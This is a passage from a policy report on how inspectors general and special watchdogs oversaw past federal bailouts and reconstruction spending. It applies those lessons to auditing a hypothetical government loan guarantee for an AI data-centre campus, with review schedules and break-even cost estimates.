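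Insurance Journal's *GAO Report Raises Questions About New York Fed in 2008 AIG Bailout* (2011) reports that GAO also doubted whether the New York Fed had tried hard enough. Barofsky conceded that nobody could know whether a tougher approach would have worked. The New York Fed got its loan back in full, and Maiden Lane III and a sister company together made a net gain of about $9.4 billion. The public therefore did not lose money on this transaction but might have gained more.

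SIGTARP could not have commented in time, because Barofsky took office five weeks after the deal. An earlier watchdog could have asked in September what the New York Fed would do if the private lenders withdrew, and in November why one firm's refusal should protect all the others, though it could not have negotiated with the counterparties. The Energy Department could face the same pressure if a data centre borrower ran out of cash. It would be better placed if it had drafted rescue terms before the borrower first drew any money.

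The AIG case is also relevant to how much agencies should publish. Federal Reserve officials at first refused to name the counterparties, warning that disclosure could destabilise AIG and the markets. AIG named them after pressure from Congress and the public, and SIGTARP found no sign of harm. This is only one case, but it is a reason to ask for evidence when an agency says disclosing a deal's terms would be dangerous.

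### The loan to YRC

The closest precedent for the newer AI deals is a pandemic loan to the trucking company YRC Worldwide. In July 2020, the Treasury agreed to lend it $700 million under a part of the CARES Act meant for businesses critical to national security. In return, the government received 29.6 per cent of its shares. About $300 million of the loan was for obligations such as health and pension contributions, and $400 million was for trucks and trailers.

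Under the Treasury's test, a company qualified if it had a top secret facility clearance or a defence contract with the highest priority rating. YRC had neither, but the Treasury could also accept a company if the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence certified that it was critical to national security, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper certified YRC. The government's main argument was that YRC carried 68 per cent of the Defense Department's shipments that were too small to fill a truck.

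The Congressional Oversight Commission questioned the security claim and the chances of repayment. YRC had been in financial trouble for years before the pandemic, and other trucking companies could carry at least some of the freight. The Justice Department was also suing YRC at the time for allegedly overcharging the Defense Department. In 2022, the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported that career Pentagon officials had advised against the certification.

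SIGPR had jurisdiction over the loan, but its head had been in office for only about a month and had very few staff. Nobody independent of the two departments was required to check the security claim before the Treasury signed the loan.

The company, by then called Yellow, shut down and filed for bankruptcy in the summer of 2023. It repaid the Treasury in full, with interest, in early 2024, after selling many of its freight terminals. The shares were much less secure than the loan, because shareholders are paid after all creditors in a bankruptcy.

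Full repayment doesn't show that the security test worked. The company failed three years after the government declared it critical, and other carriers took over its freight. The collateral protected the loan because it was mostly land and buildings in locations other trucking companies wanted. A data centre's chips could lose much of their value in three years.

The Defense Department is also a large customer of the example campus, so it would have a similar interest in keeping its supplier in business. If the Energy Department justified the guarantee on security grounds, a reviewer should ask which computing the military could not buy elsewhere, how long a switch would take, and whether career officials agreed. The reviewer would need answers from someone other than the company before signing.

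### Can a watchdog audit a deal it advised on?

A watchdog that helps to shape a deal may be reluctant to criticise it later. GAO's auditing standards treat this as a threat to independence and bar auditors from making management decisions. An agency might also cite the watchdog's involvement to deflect criticism. In the public summary of its conflict-of-interest rules, the Treasury mentioned SIGTARP's advice and noted that a SIGTARP representative had attended most of the meetings with the finalists for managing the funds.

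SIGTARP later audited that selection. *Selecting Fund Managers for the Legacy Securities Public-Private Investment Program* (2010) concluded that the Treasury had built "a reasonable architecture" for choosing managers, but it also found problems. Fortune's *Watchdog flags Treasury for toxic asset confusion* (2010) reports, for example, that one firm ended up with no apparent role in the programme.

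This evidence is encouraging but limited. SIGTARP's harshest criticism of the programme concerned the missing walls, where the Treasury had rejected its advice. It is easier for a watchdog to criticise an agency that ignored its advice than one that followed it and still ended up with a bad deal. Neither the October trades nor the selection audit was clearly a case of the latter.

Some simple rules would reduce the risk. The watchdog should comment in writing on risks and missing evidence, without approving the deal or choosing between bidders. The agency should reply in writing and make the decision itself. Both documents should become public once the deal closes, except for real trade secrets. The agency should not be able to present the watchdog's silence as approval.

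A different team should do the later audit. In a small office, the two teams may still share a boss, so an outside auditor would be better for any part of the deal that changed because of the watchdog's advice. The lead arrangement suggested earlier for the example campus makes this fairly easy. The Energy Department's inspector general could comment on the guarantee before signing, and either the Pentagon's inspector general or GAO could lead the later review of those comments.

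Early review could also delay good projects. A deadline of 15 working days for comments would limit the delay, and a loan guarantee of this size takes far longer than that to negotiate. In an emergency, the agency could sign first and receive the comments before the second draw. A watchdog that refused to advise would be keeping its independence by staying quiet about mistakes it could see.

### A review calendar for the example campus

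If nobody reviews the campus in advance and a watchdog arrives in month 15, the company will already have made three of its five draws, at months 0, 6 and 12. Those draws total $2.4 billion, or 60 per cent of the guaranteed loans.

A six-month audit would finish in month 21, after the company had made its fourth draw, so the findings could affect only the last $800 million. An alert letter sent after six weeks would arrive before that draw, while the Energy Department could still hold back $1.6 billion. A watchdog that arrives late should therefore review the next payment first and the history of the deal later.

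An earlier start would allow a review before every draw. The calendar below assumes that the contract requires private money to keep pace with public money. Since $6 billion of the building cost is private money and $4 billion is guaranteed, the company would have to put in $1.2 billion of private money for each $800 million draw.

| Month | What to review | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months before signing | Draft terms, and the 5 per cent loss estimate | The estimate assumes that the Defense Department will keep buying after its five-year commitment ends |
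| 0, before signing and the first draw | Final contract, compared with the draft | Someone has dropped the records clause or the private money requirement |
| 3 | First quarterly accounts | The company has put in less than $1.2 billion of private money |
| 5 | Invoices from the first draw | High prices paid to sister companies, or contracts split to stay below an approval limit |
| 11 | Building progress and power connection | The company has spent $4 billion, 40 per cent of the budget, but engineers judge the campus much less than 40 per cent complete |
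| 17 | Customer contracts and chip inventory | Few customers besides the Defense Department, or chips that belong to another company |
| 23 | Cash forecast and resale value of the collateral | The company needs the last draw to pay interest on the earlier ones |

From month 5, each review except the quarterly accounts takes place a month before a draw, which leaves time for an alert letter and a reply. Events such as a change of owner, the departure of key staff or a sudden rise in a major supplier's prices should trigger an immediate review.

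Two or three of these signs together would justify holding the next draw until the company explained them. None of the signs proves that the company will fail, since construction is often late for ordinary reasons and a new data centre may sign most of its customers near completion.

In the earlier example, the company fails at month 20 owing $3.2 billion. If the review in month 17 had led the Energy Department to withhold the fourth draw, the company would have owed $2.4 billion. The public's loss would have fallen from $960 million to $720 million at a 70 per cent recovery, and from $1.92 billion to $1.44 billion at a 40 per cent recovery.

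These savings assume the recovery rate stays the same, which may be optimistic. A half-built campus could sell for much less than a nearly finished one, and withholding $800 million could push a struggling company into bankruptcy. Before stopping a draw, the Energy Department would have to compare the likely loss on an unfinished campus with the likely loss after lending more. The watchdog can make sure the department has done this calculation, and check its assumptions, before the money goes out.

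## Getting findings acted on

Inspectors general can only recommend, so an agency can read a warning, disagree with it and release the money anyway. Under a legal definition that SIGIR quoted in one of its reports, even a decision that no action is necessary counts as "final action" as soon as managers make it.

Congress has mostly added duties to inform and explain. Since 2016, inspectors general have had to send their recommendations to the relevant congressional committees as well as to the agency head, according to the Congressional Research Service. U.S. Congress' *111th Congress Public Law 15* (2009) set a stricter rule for the bank rescue. It required the Treasury to correct the deficiencies that SIGTARP identified, though the Treasury could still refuse by certifying to Congress that no action was "necessary or appropriate."

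### How much advice agencies took

| Who advised whom | Recommendations | Implemented | Partly implemented | Not implemented or still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGAR to the Defense Department | 543 | 321 (59 per cent) | No separate count | 222 |
| SIGAR to the State Department | 354 | 263 (74 per cent) | No separate count | 91 |
| SIGAR to USAID | 577 | 494 (86 per cent) | No separate count | 83 |
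| SIGTARP to the Treasury, on two housing programmes | 285 | 98 (34 per cent) | 105 | 82 |
| GAO to the Treasury, on the bank rescue | 60 | 45 (75 per cent) | 5 | 10 |

By SIGAR's final count, from September 2025, agencies had implemented 1,085 of its nearly 1,500 recommendations, or 73 per cent. Only five were still open, and SIGAR passed those to standing inspectors general. It had closed the remaining 400 or so without the agencies implementing them.

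SIGTARP (2023) counts only advice on housing, not advice on the banks. GAO made its count in September 2011. The Treasury fully or partly implemented 83 per cent of the GAO advice counted and 71 per cent of the SIGTARP advice. It looks much more receptive to GAO if only fully implemented advice counts, because partly implemented advice accounts for most of that gap.

The percentages also depend on when they are calculated. In January 2015, SIGAR reported that the Defense Department had implemented 77 per cent of its recommendations. SIGAR's *Department of Defense* (2020) put the figure for the next 219 at 38 per cent, but 83 of those were still open. If SIGAR counted the same way throughout, Defense eventually implemented 76 of the 211 recommendations that were still open in those two reports or were issued later. The Afghan government fell in August 2021, so many of these recommendations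 presumably no longer applied.

A recommendation that SIGAR closed had not necessarily been implemented. When an agency had not resolved a recommendation within two years, SIGAR gave the agency 90 days' notice and then closed the recommendation as unimplemented. The meaning of "implemented" can also be unclear, and LexBlog's *New SIGAR Audit Report Says Very Little* (2015) criticized SIGAR for not defining it. Many recommendations asked the Defense Department to decide whether a contractor's costs were allowable, and the department could presumably implement one of those by deciding that the contractor could keep the money.

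### Mortgage advice the Treasury refused

SIGTARP's longest argument with the Treasury was about the Home Affordable Modification Program, the 2009 mortgage programme that gained a trial period after SIGTARP's early warning. The Treasury said the programme would help as many as 3 to 4 million people avoid foreclosure by paying mortgage companies, known as servicers, to lower homeowners' payments.

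SIGTARP repeatedly asked the Treasury to set measurable goals, including how many homeowners would get a lasting reduction. The Treasury replied that a numerical benchmark for success would not be useful, and preferred to publish figures on various parts of the programme. Barofsky told a House subcommittee in March 2011 that the Treasury kept changing its definition of success, first citing the number of trials offered to homeowners and then the number started.

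Trial mortgage modifications were a poor measure because so many failed. At the end of 2010, just under 522,000 homeowners had permanent modifications, while servicers had cancelled more than 792,000 trial and permanent modifications. A homeowner whose trial failed could owe back payments and late fees even after paying every reduced instalment on time.

The Treasury also resisted advice to penalise servicers that broke the rules. By the end of 2010, it had withheld money from servicers only for failing to supply data. Its officials argued that servicers might leave the voluntary programme if penalised, and that Congress had given the Treasury no power to impose fines. Yet in a November 2009 press release, the Treasury had warned servicers of possible monetary penalties. It later withheld payments from two servicers and said that this, along with non-financial remedies, had improved their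 performance.

The Treasury's own compliance reviews supported SIGTARP's concern, finding that servicers had wrongly removed homeowners from the programme, labelled up-to-date borrowers as delinquent, and set payments too high. By March 2012, 794,748 homeowners had permanent modifications, according to SIGTARP's *The Net Present Value Test's Impact on the Home Affordable Modification Program* (2012). That is about a quarter of the low end of the original range.

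A target would have exposed the shortfall earlier and made it harder to redefine success, though it would not by itself have led to more mortgage modifications. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner conceded that the payments to servicers had "not been powerful enough", which may have mattered more than the lack of targets. The worry that servicers would leave was reasonable, and it came from the programme's design. An agency negotiating with a data centre developer can avoid this problem by writing its targets and penalties into the contract before the developer receives any public money.

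### Recommendations closed on paper

Inspectors general can at least see when an agency openly refuses a recommendation. In July 2011, the State Department told SIGIR it had closed 38 of 45 open recommendations on Iraq. SIGIR agreed to close only 13, and State had implemented four of those. It had said it would not act on five others. State may well have done some of the remaining work without documenting it, but SIGIR could not tell.

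The most expensive example is the payroll of the Afghan security forces. The Defense Department paid the Afghan government more than $3 billion for salaries, some of them for nonexistent "ghost soldiers." SIGAR published four reports on these payments, part of an 11-year series on military payroll. It concluded that the department had continued to disregard its advice on controls and had overpaid by more than $500 million.

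In October 2010, SIGAR made ten recommendations to stop overpayments to Afghan civilian officials and payments to nonexistent employees. In July 2017, it found that State and USAID still had not carried out all of them and were paying salaries without the safeguards it had recommended.

The watchdog should close a recommendation only after seeing evidence that the agency has acted, such as payroll records that match real employees. The agency's own report should not be enough. The watchdog should also check serious recommendations again a year or so later.

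### Warnings about the Afghan forces

Some of SIGAR's most important findings were about problems that no agency could fix. In 2017, it reported that the US government had been ill-prepared to build an Afghan army and police force. In January 2019, it found that the Afghan air force would not be able to operate all 159 Black Hawk helicopters the Defense Department planned to buy for it.

Sopko (2020), in *SIGAR's Lessons Learned Program and Lessons from the Long War*, described how the military kept revising its measures of the Afghan forces' readiness, which made progress easier to show, and eventually classified the results. The military also stopped collecting data on how many districts the government controlled, which it had called the most important measure of success. It said the data were unreliable and no longer useful. Sopko observed that the trend had also turned negative.

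The Afghan forces collapsed 19 months after that speech. SIGAR had documented their weaknesses for years. That is different from predicting a sudden collapse, and the US withdrawal removed support that the forces depended on. But anyone who read SIGAR's reports had good reason to doubt official claims of progress.

The Defense Department could have fixed the payroll or bought fewer helicopters, but only the president and Congress could decide whether the United States should keep trying to build a modern state in Afghanistan during a war. SIGAR did not advise on that decision because its reports covered reconstruction, not the broader question of the US presence. Several former senior officials later told SIGAR that success might never have been achievable.

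Sopko proposed that agencies alert Congress to problems by ranking their best and worst projects every year and by reporting serious risks to major projects as they find them, much as listed companies must tell their investors. Agencies may resist. When Sopko asked Defense, State and USAID in 2013 for their ten most and ten least successful projects, none supplied the lists.

The duty to report risks seems well suited to data centres. Government support for a data centre campus assumes that customers will want its computing for years. If that demand did not last, an early report could let Congress stop approving similar deals, whereas better paperwork in the loan office would not help.

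### Why agencies did not act

Open disagreement explains only some failures to implement recommendations. By 2015, SIGAR had closed 35 recommendations to Defense as unimplemented. It closed only seven of them because the department disagreed or did nothing. It closed 15 because the department had not supplied enough evidence of action, seven because the department had acted too slowly, and six because SIGAR's own planned audits might supersede them.

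Nobody senior at the Defense Department was responsible for SIGAR's recommendations, although the department had a follow-up official for those from GAO and its own inspector general. Defense officials gave SIGAR several explanations for late action:

- The right people did not always receive the reports.
- SIGAR's requests for documents were unclear.
- Staff in Afghanistan changed too often to know about old recommendations.
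- SIGAR's letters did not always give a 60-day deadline.

SIGAR checked the 69 reports involved and found that it had sent all of them to the appropriate officials. The department was partly right about deadlines, since some letters did not mention the 60-day deadline. Its point about turnover was also fair, because its officials in Afghanistan typically left after six to nine months. That is a good reason to give the job to somebody in Washington, which the department agreed to do.

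Recommendations can also become outdated before an agency acts on them. Safeguard Properties' *GAO-15-813* reproduces a 2015 summary in which GAO said it had closed six bank rescue recommendations unimplemented, generally because the Treasury had not acted before the programmes changed or began to wind down.

Good timing helped SIGTARP in April 2020, when unemployment was rising and a housing programme it oversaw had $685 million left. It recommended using the money, for example to help people who had lost their jobs pay their mortgages. The Treasury extended a deadline and let four states reopen their programmes, which helped about 12,000 more homeowners.

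Long lists of small recommendations may bury the important ones. Of SIGTARP's 285 recommendations on housing, 49 sought to recover a total of $13.1 million, including money that state agencies had spent on parties at a casino and a country club. The Treasury recovered about $1.1 million and said the rest complied with federal cost rules. Auditors should pursue this sort of waste, but each of the 49 counts as much in the totals as the advice to set goals for the whole mortgage programme. A watchdog could reduce the problem by naming the three or four most important recommendations in each report.

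The effect of tone is harder to judge, because the counts above can't show whether politer reports would have done better. Barofsky called the number of permanent modifications "feeble", and Sopko spoke of "hubris and mendacity" in Afghanistan. Such language gets attention, but it can also make a finding look partisan. A House Oversight Committee press release, *TARP IG Treasury Out of Touch or Guilty of Cynical Manipulation*, used SIGTARP's findings to attack the administration within a few weeks of their publication.

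### Which levers work

Of the ways to get findings acted on, congressional hearings have the best evidence. Feinstein (2018), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies from inspector general reports, GAO lists and newspaper editorials. He checked whether Congress held a hearing on each problem within a year and whether the problem came up again the next year. Problems that got a hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. The true effect could be smaller, because critics may sometimes have moved on even though the problem remained, and committees may choose problems that agencies are already likely to fix.

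*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) used a more direct measure, the share of an agency's payments that were improper. That share fell very slightly in the years after the agency's officials testified about the problem. The average effect of a hearing was about a tenth of the one-percentage-point annual fall in a programme's rate that the White House budget office has treated as a success. Committee reports, new laws and executive orders had no consistent effect.

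The two studies are compatible, since a hearing probably does more to fix one specific failure than to improve payment systems across a large department. Overvalued collateral at one data centre is closer to a specific failure.

Control over money can get findings acted on faster. Eight months after SIGAR's report on the Black Hawks, a Senate subcommittee recommended cutting the next year's purchases by $463 million and told the Defense Department to suspend buying. The department reduced its order from 159 helicopters to 53. The senators may have had other reasons, but the sequence is fairly convincing evidence that the report influenced them. It also shows that Congress can act when an agency is reluctant to take advice. The evidence on withholding payments from companies is thinner and rests largely on the Treasury's own account of the two mortgage servicers.

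Suspension temporarily bars a firm from winning new federal contracts, and debarment usually bars it for a set number of years. Agencies make these decisions, but a watchdog can supply the evidence. SIGAR referred 1,076 people and companies, and its work led to 141 suspensions and 582 debarments. It came to rely on these measures partly because prosecution was difficult. Some of its cases waited seven to nine years for the Justice Department's fraud section to decide whether to bring charges.

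Those numbers show that agencies will use the power, but not how much fraud it prevented. Most of the firms were probably easy to replace. An agency would find it much harder to debar one of the few companies that can build a large data centre, and debarment would not normally cancel the company's existing contracts.

SIGAR was the strongest advocate of publicity. POGO's *SIGAR Tells Fellow Watchdogs to Shout from the Rooftops* reports that its deputy head, Gene Aloise, told other auditors that "if it's worth publishing, it's worth publicizing." Aloise argued that news coverage gets past subordinates who keep bad news from senior officials, and that it deters contractors from cutting corners. Sopko agreed that watchdogs need to highlight problems in public.

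Press coverage helped save SIGIR from early closure in 2006. But SIGAR publicised almost everything it did, and by mid-2019 the Defense Department had implemented only 38 per cent of SIGAR's recent advice. Publicity may work mainly by alerting Congress. It can also make agencies more secretive. USAID wanted Afghan ministries to redact assessments of their own finances before SIGAR saw them, and an official admitted the documents were "mainly embarrassing."

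There is little evidence that requiring agencies to explain refusals in writing changes their decisions. During most of the mortgage dispute, the 2009 law required the Treasury to act on SIGTARP's findings or certify that no action was necessary or appropriate, and the Treasury still rejected SIGTARP's main advice. Required explanations can also become routine. The Justice Department covered the recommendations it had received within the past year in one sentence, which said that as of December 2025 it was implementing them, waiting for the auditors to close them, or waiting to discuss them.

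POGO's *Watchdogs Need to Bark About Their Recommendations* proposes that officials explain publicly and in detail why they refuse a recommendation. This would be more useful because a committee could question them about specific reasons. Public trackers are also inexpensive, but their totals need careful interpretation. HUD OIG's *Recommendation Dashboard* shows open recommendations at the housing department falling from 1,733 in March 2020 to 694 five years later, but the office had also issued far fewer new ones, 185 in 2024 compared with 853 in 2017.

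Seven-day letters, which warn Congress of a flagrant problem, are too rare for anyone to measure their effect. GAO found only one inspector general who had sent any in the three years beginning in fiscal 2008, according to Federal News Network, and none between 1990 and mid-1998. Inspectors general often use the letter only as a threat, which may work without leaving a record. EPA OIG (2019) sent one after the agency's chief of staff twice failed to cooperate fully.

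### One finding at the example campus

Suppose auditors examine the collateral for the guaranteed loans in month 9. The Energy Department has assumed that if the company failed at month 20, owing $3.2 billion, the government would recover 70 per cent, or $2.24 billion, including $1.2 billion from selling chips. The auditors collect actual resale prices for chips of the same model and age and conclude that the chips would fetch only $720 million.

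The expected recovery falls by $480 million to $1.76 billion, or 55 per cent, so the public's loss in a failure rises from $960 million to $1.44 billion. The official cost of the guarantee should rise too. Ignoring fees and timing, a 5 per cent loss estimate with 70 per cent recovery implies about a one-in-six chance of default. With 55 per cent recovery and the same chance of default, the loss estimate rises to 7.5 per cent, which raises the official cost from $200 million to $300 million.

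The auditors recommend that the company replace $480 million of guaranteed borrowing with its own money. The company would draw $320 million in month 12 instead of $800 million and still build the same campus. If it then failed at month 20, it would owe $2.72 billion, and the public's loss would be back to $960 million.

| Month | Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Send the draft finding and the resale data to the loan office | Energy Department's inspector general |
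| 10 | Accept the valuation, or supply better evidence | Head of the loan office, by name |
| 11 | Publish the final report with the reply, and send the chip prices to the committees in confidence | Inspector general |
| 12 | Accept or refuse in writing before the draw | Secretary of Energy |

If the Secretary has not answered by month 12, the department should hold the disputed $480 million and release the rest. Holding the whole draw could stop construction over a disagreement about part of it. The loan agreement has to allow the hold from the start, or the company could sue for the money.

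The Secretary might have good reasons to refuse. The market for used chips is small, and a buyer might pay more for chips already running in a finished building than for the same chips in boxes. In that case, the Secretary should publish the reasoning and send the department's price evidence to the committees. The law could then make the department wait 15 working days before releasing the $480 million, which would give a committee time to hold a hearing.

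After that, the department could pay. Giving the inspector general a veto would make the office partly responsible for the loan it audits, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled out vetoes by congressional committees. Congress could still pass a law limiting the last two draws, worth $1.6 billion, or ask GAO for an independent valuation before month 18.

Debarment would not fit this finding, because the department made the mistake. It would be relevant if the company had knowingly given false information about the chips.

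If the Secretary accepts the recommendation, the inspector general should keep it open until auditors have seen the company's $480 million in the project's account. Closing it on a promise to add the money later would let the department report the problem as solved while the public still faced the same risk.

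## Measuring whether the watchdog is worth its cost

The special inspectors general claimed to have returned about $3 to $31 for each dollar they cost. The ratios are hard to compare because the offices counted different things. They are also a poor guide to what an AI infrastructure watchdog should expect, because it could do good work for years and recover nothing if the borrowers it oversaw repaid their loans.

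### What the offices claimed

| Office | Cost | Criminal cases | Claimed benefit | Claimed benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR | About $245 million | 90 convictions | $1.8 billion | About $7 |
| SIGAR | $22 million in fiscal 2025; no lifetime total found | 171 convictions | $4.6 billion | Unknown |
| SIGTARP | About $355 million by 2020 (implied) | 328 defendants sent to prison | More than $11 billion by 2020 | $31 |
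| SIGPR | $62.3 million | 32 guilty pleas | $196.5 million | About $3 |

SIGIR's cost and total benefit come from its own final report, as quoted in beSpacific's *Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction issues final report to Congress*. SIGPR's figures come from a fact sheet that Government Executive reported. In 2020 SIGTARP claimed that it had recovered more than $11 billion, a 31-fold return, which implies the cost in the table.

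SIGAR was already closing in fiscal 2025, and its last quarterly report lists 62 employees, about as many as its investigations branch alone had in 2014. If the office averaged $40 million a year over 17 years, which is only a guess, it cost about $680 million and claimed roughly $7 in benefits for each dollar it spent.

A few large cases can dominate these totals. SIGTARP at one point counted $1.58 billion in recoveries, according to National Mortgage Professional's *SIGTARP Recovers $1.58 Billion to Date*. Much of the later increase probably came from Justice Department actions against the largest banks, which SIGTARP lists among its results. In fiscal year 2020, SIGTARP counted $157 million, about five times its average annual cost.

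SIGPR's total may depend even more on a single quarter. If the $196.5 million includes the $109.7 million in restitution that courts ordered in late 2024, SIGPR's return without that restitution falls to about $1.40 per dollar.

The savings an office can report also depend heavily on how much money it may examine. GAO's *COVID-19* (2025) credits the agency's pandemic work with at least $43.9 billion in savings, more than 200 times SIGPR's figure. But GAO could examine the whole pandemic response, while SIGPR oversaw about $20 billion of loans.

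### What counts as a saving

SIGIR's return depends heavily on what counts as a benefit. Its auditors questioned about $641 million of costs and identified another $974 million that agencies could put to better use, for a potential benefit of $1.61 billion. SIGIR (2013) put the actual savings at nearly $645 million. Courts had also ordered more than $192 million in fines, restitution and other payments. Counting only the actual savings and the court orders, SIGIR returned about $3.40 per dollar, less than half its headline figure. Even $3.40 may be too high, because defendants do not always pay what courts order.

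Auditors question a cost when it seems to break a rule or lacks paperwork, but the government may not get the money back. Private accounting firms carried out 297 financial audits for SIGAR, covering more than $10 billion. They questioned $541 million, and agencies agreed to recover $35 million, or about 6 per cent of that amount.

Agencies often had good reasons to accept the rest. Some contractors found the missing documents after the audit, and some costs turned out to comply with the contract. In other cases SIGAR gave up because the agency had done nothing for so long. USAID had already settled all claims with one contractor when auditors found $112,185 of doubtful costs, so it could no longer try to recover the money.

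SIGAR's $4.6 billion consists of $2.51 billion from audits and inspections and $2.10 billion from investigations. The audit and inspection total is mostly spending that agencies cancelled or reduced. The largest example is $600 million for Afghan forces' buildings that the Defense Department decided not to build, followed by the $463 million cut in helicopter purchases.

SIGAR generally used the agency's own estimate of a saving, but sometimes extended it over several years. For example, the Defense Department put the maintenance savings from one change at $5.5 million a year, and SIGAR counted more than $16.5 million. This is reasonable if the department would have kept paying for the whole period, but nobody can check that.

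The investigations half includes more than $400 million from a prosecution in which the court had not yet set the financial penalties. This is almost certainly the case of Douglas Edelman, a fuel contractor who pleaded guilty to tax crimes in May 2025. Without that amount, SIGAR's total would be about $4.2 billion.

It is less clear how SIGAR treated the $541 million of questioned costs. Its summary lists questioned costs among the savings, but its appendix describes counting what agencies actually saved or recovered.

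The figures for all inspectors general show the same mixture. CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* (2025) claims $71.1 billion in benefits for fiscal year 2024, or about $18 for each dollar of their combined $3.9 billion budgets. Of that total, $52.7 billion came from audit recommendations, which agencies may or may not follow. Investigations supplied the other $18.4 billion, or about $4.70 per budget dollar. For fiscal year 2025, CIGIE reported $65.6 billion in "potential savings" and a return of about $17 per dollar.

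### The losses in Afghanistan

SIGAR also estimated how much of the $148.2 billion appropriated for Afghanistan was lost to waste, fraud or abuse. A team of auditors, investigators and analysts reviewed 793 reports and 659 closed investigations, using GAO's definitions. Waste is careless, extravagant or purposeless spending, even if it breaks no law. Fraud is getting something of value through wilful misrepresentation. Abuse is improper conduct that a prudent person would avoid, such as misusing a position for private gain. The team gave each instance a low and a high value, and reviewers checked the entries.

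| Category | Instances | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | 1,160 | $24.1 billion to $27.3 billion | About 93 per cent |
| Abuse | 49 | $1.3 billion | 4 to 5 per cent |
| Fraud | 118 | $594 million | About 2 per cent |
| Total | 1,327 | $26.0 billion to $29.2 billion | 100 per cent |

(The waste row is what remains after subtracting fraud and abuse from SIGAR's totals.)

The total is 18 to 20 per cent of the money appropriated. SIGIR's equivalent total for Iraq was at least $8 billion of $53 billion, or 15 per cent, according to POGO's *SIGIR Releases Its Final Report*. Neither office examined a random sample, so the true share could be higher.

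It could also be lower, because much of the total comes from judging whole programmes to be waste. Two items, $7.3 billion for fighting the drug trade and $4.7 billion for stabilising contested areas, make up nearly half of SIGAR's low estimate. SIGAR also counted as waste all $675 million spent by a Pentagon business task force, although about $70 million of that went to projects that met their objectives. When SIGAR inspected 90 civilian sites in late 2024, three years after the Taliban took over, 78 were still working as intended.

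Much of the $4.6 billion saved was money that agencies never spent, so it was never part of the $26 billion lost. Dividing the savings by the losses therefore would not give a success rate.

Sopko, who started work on SIGAR's final report before President Trump fired him, thought the published version was a good summary but had the wrong emphasis. In Straight Arrow News' *US spent $145 billion rebuilding Afghanistan. Nearly $30 billion was wasted*, he said the report should have focused less on listing audits and investigations and more on "what were the big issues, and what did we really learn?" He wanted it to include the hard questions officials should answer before rebuilding anywhere else.

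This is a little unfair, since the report's last chapter gives former officials' views on whether the effort could ever have succeeded. SIGAR also began publishing its waste totals under Sopko, in 2018, after Congress asked for them. But he is right that a total of $26 billion doesn't help Congress decide which future programme to refuse.

### Auditors or investigators

If about 93 per cent of the loss was waste, a new office should hire mostly auditors, because investigators can do little about waste that broke no law.

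The percentage should be read with caution because the $594 million in fraud is a minimum. SIGAR counted fraud only where a court or similar process had established it, and convictions were hard to get. Afghan prosecutors often refused cases against well-connected people, and in 2013 a senior US diplomat told a Justice Department official to stop investigating two prominent Afghans linked to a bank fraud of nearly $1 billion.

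Fraud and abuse made up only about 7 per cent of the losses SIGAR found, but its investigators produced about 46 per cent of its claimed savings. The investigators may therefore have been good value.

A watchdog for AI infrastructure should still have more auditors than investigators, because the biggest risks are probably underpriced guarantees and overvalued collateral. At SIGAR's final cost per employee, $25 million a year would pay for about 70 people. The watchdog might sensibly start with 55 auditors and specialists in credit, chips and power, plus 15 investigators and support staff. SIGTARP's later budget would be a poor model because about 86 per cent of it was for investigations.

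### Why it is hard to credit the watchdog

No office could compare its results with what would have happened without it. The Defense Department might have cancelled some of its $600 million of Afghan buildings even without SIGAR, as foreign troops left. Deterrence is even harder to detect, since a contractor who decides not to inflate an invoice leaves no record of the decision.

Judging an office by convictions gives it a reason to choose easy cases. SIGAR at first pursued the largest thefts and the most important suspects, but later shifted towards people whom prosecutors could find and charge in the United States. This was probably the right choice, but it means the 171 convictions reflect who was within reach as well as who stole the most.

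Several agencies can claim the same recovery. The Internal Revenue Service worked with SIGAR on the Edelman case, and SIGTARP credited its results to joint work with prosecutors, the FBI and other inspectors general. PRAC's *Report to Congress* (2025) lists $261.9 million in recoveries from a risk model PRAC built for the inspector general of the federal pension insurer. Both offices deserve some credit, but adding up their separate claims could count the money twice.

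Experiments abroad avoid some of these problems by choosing at random whom to audit. The economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where the government told some villages in advance that it would definitely audit them. Engineers sampled the finished roads to estimate what they had really cost. Olken reported in 2007 that the certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. In Brazil, the government chose which towns to audit by lottery. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated in 2018 that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent.

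These studies are good evidence that audits deter theft, but weaker evidence about the effect of a US inspector general who can only make recommendations and is mostly looking for bad terms in a $10 billion deal. Feinstein's study of US oversight measured the effect of congressional hearings, so it doesn't isolate what inspectors general contribute.

### A break-even for the example campus

Suppose the company behind the example campus has a 20 per cent chance of defaulting after drawing the full $4 billion, and the government would recover half. A default would cost $2 billion, so the expected loss is $400 million. This is twice the Energy Department's official estimate, so using it makes the case for a watchdog look stronger.

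An office that costs $25 million a year would cost $125 million over five years, ignoring interest and inflation. To pay for itself on this deal alone, it would have to reduce the expected loss by about 31 per cent. It could do that by lowering the chance of default from 20 per cent to just under 14 per cent, or by raising the recovery from 50 per cent to about 66 per cent.

That is a lot to ask, because stopping the last $800 million draw before a default would reduce the loss by only 20 per cent, even if the office managed it every time. The collateral finding in the previous section would recover no cash, but by replacing $480 million of guaranteed borrowing with the company's own money, it would reduce the expected loss by $48 million, or nearly two years of the office's budget.

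| Assumptions | Expected loss | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $400 million | 31 per cent |
| Energy Department's official 5 per cent loss estimate | $200 million | 63 per cent |
| 20 per cent chance of default, 70 per cent recovered | $240 million | 52 per cent |
| 30 per cent chance of default, 40 per cent recovered | $720 million | 17 per cent |
| Base case, with an office costing $13 million a year | $400 million | 16 per cent |
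| Ten such deals, same office | $4 billion | 3 per cent |
| Ten such deals, office twice as large | $4 billion | 6 per cent |

The number of deals matters most. With ten campuses, the same office would break even if it raised the average recovery from 50 per cent to 51.6 per cent. Reading ten sets of contracts takes more people than reading one, but an office twice the size would still need only a 6 per cent reduction in losses. This fits the earlier case for a lead arrangement when there is only one campus.

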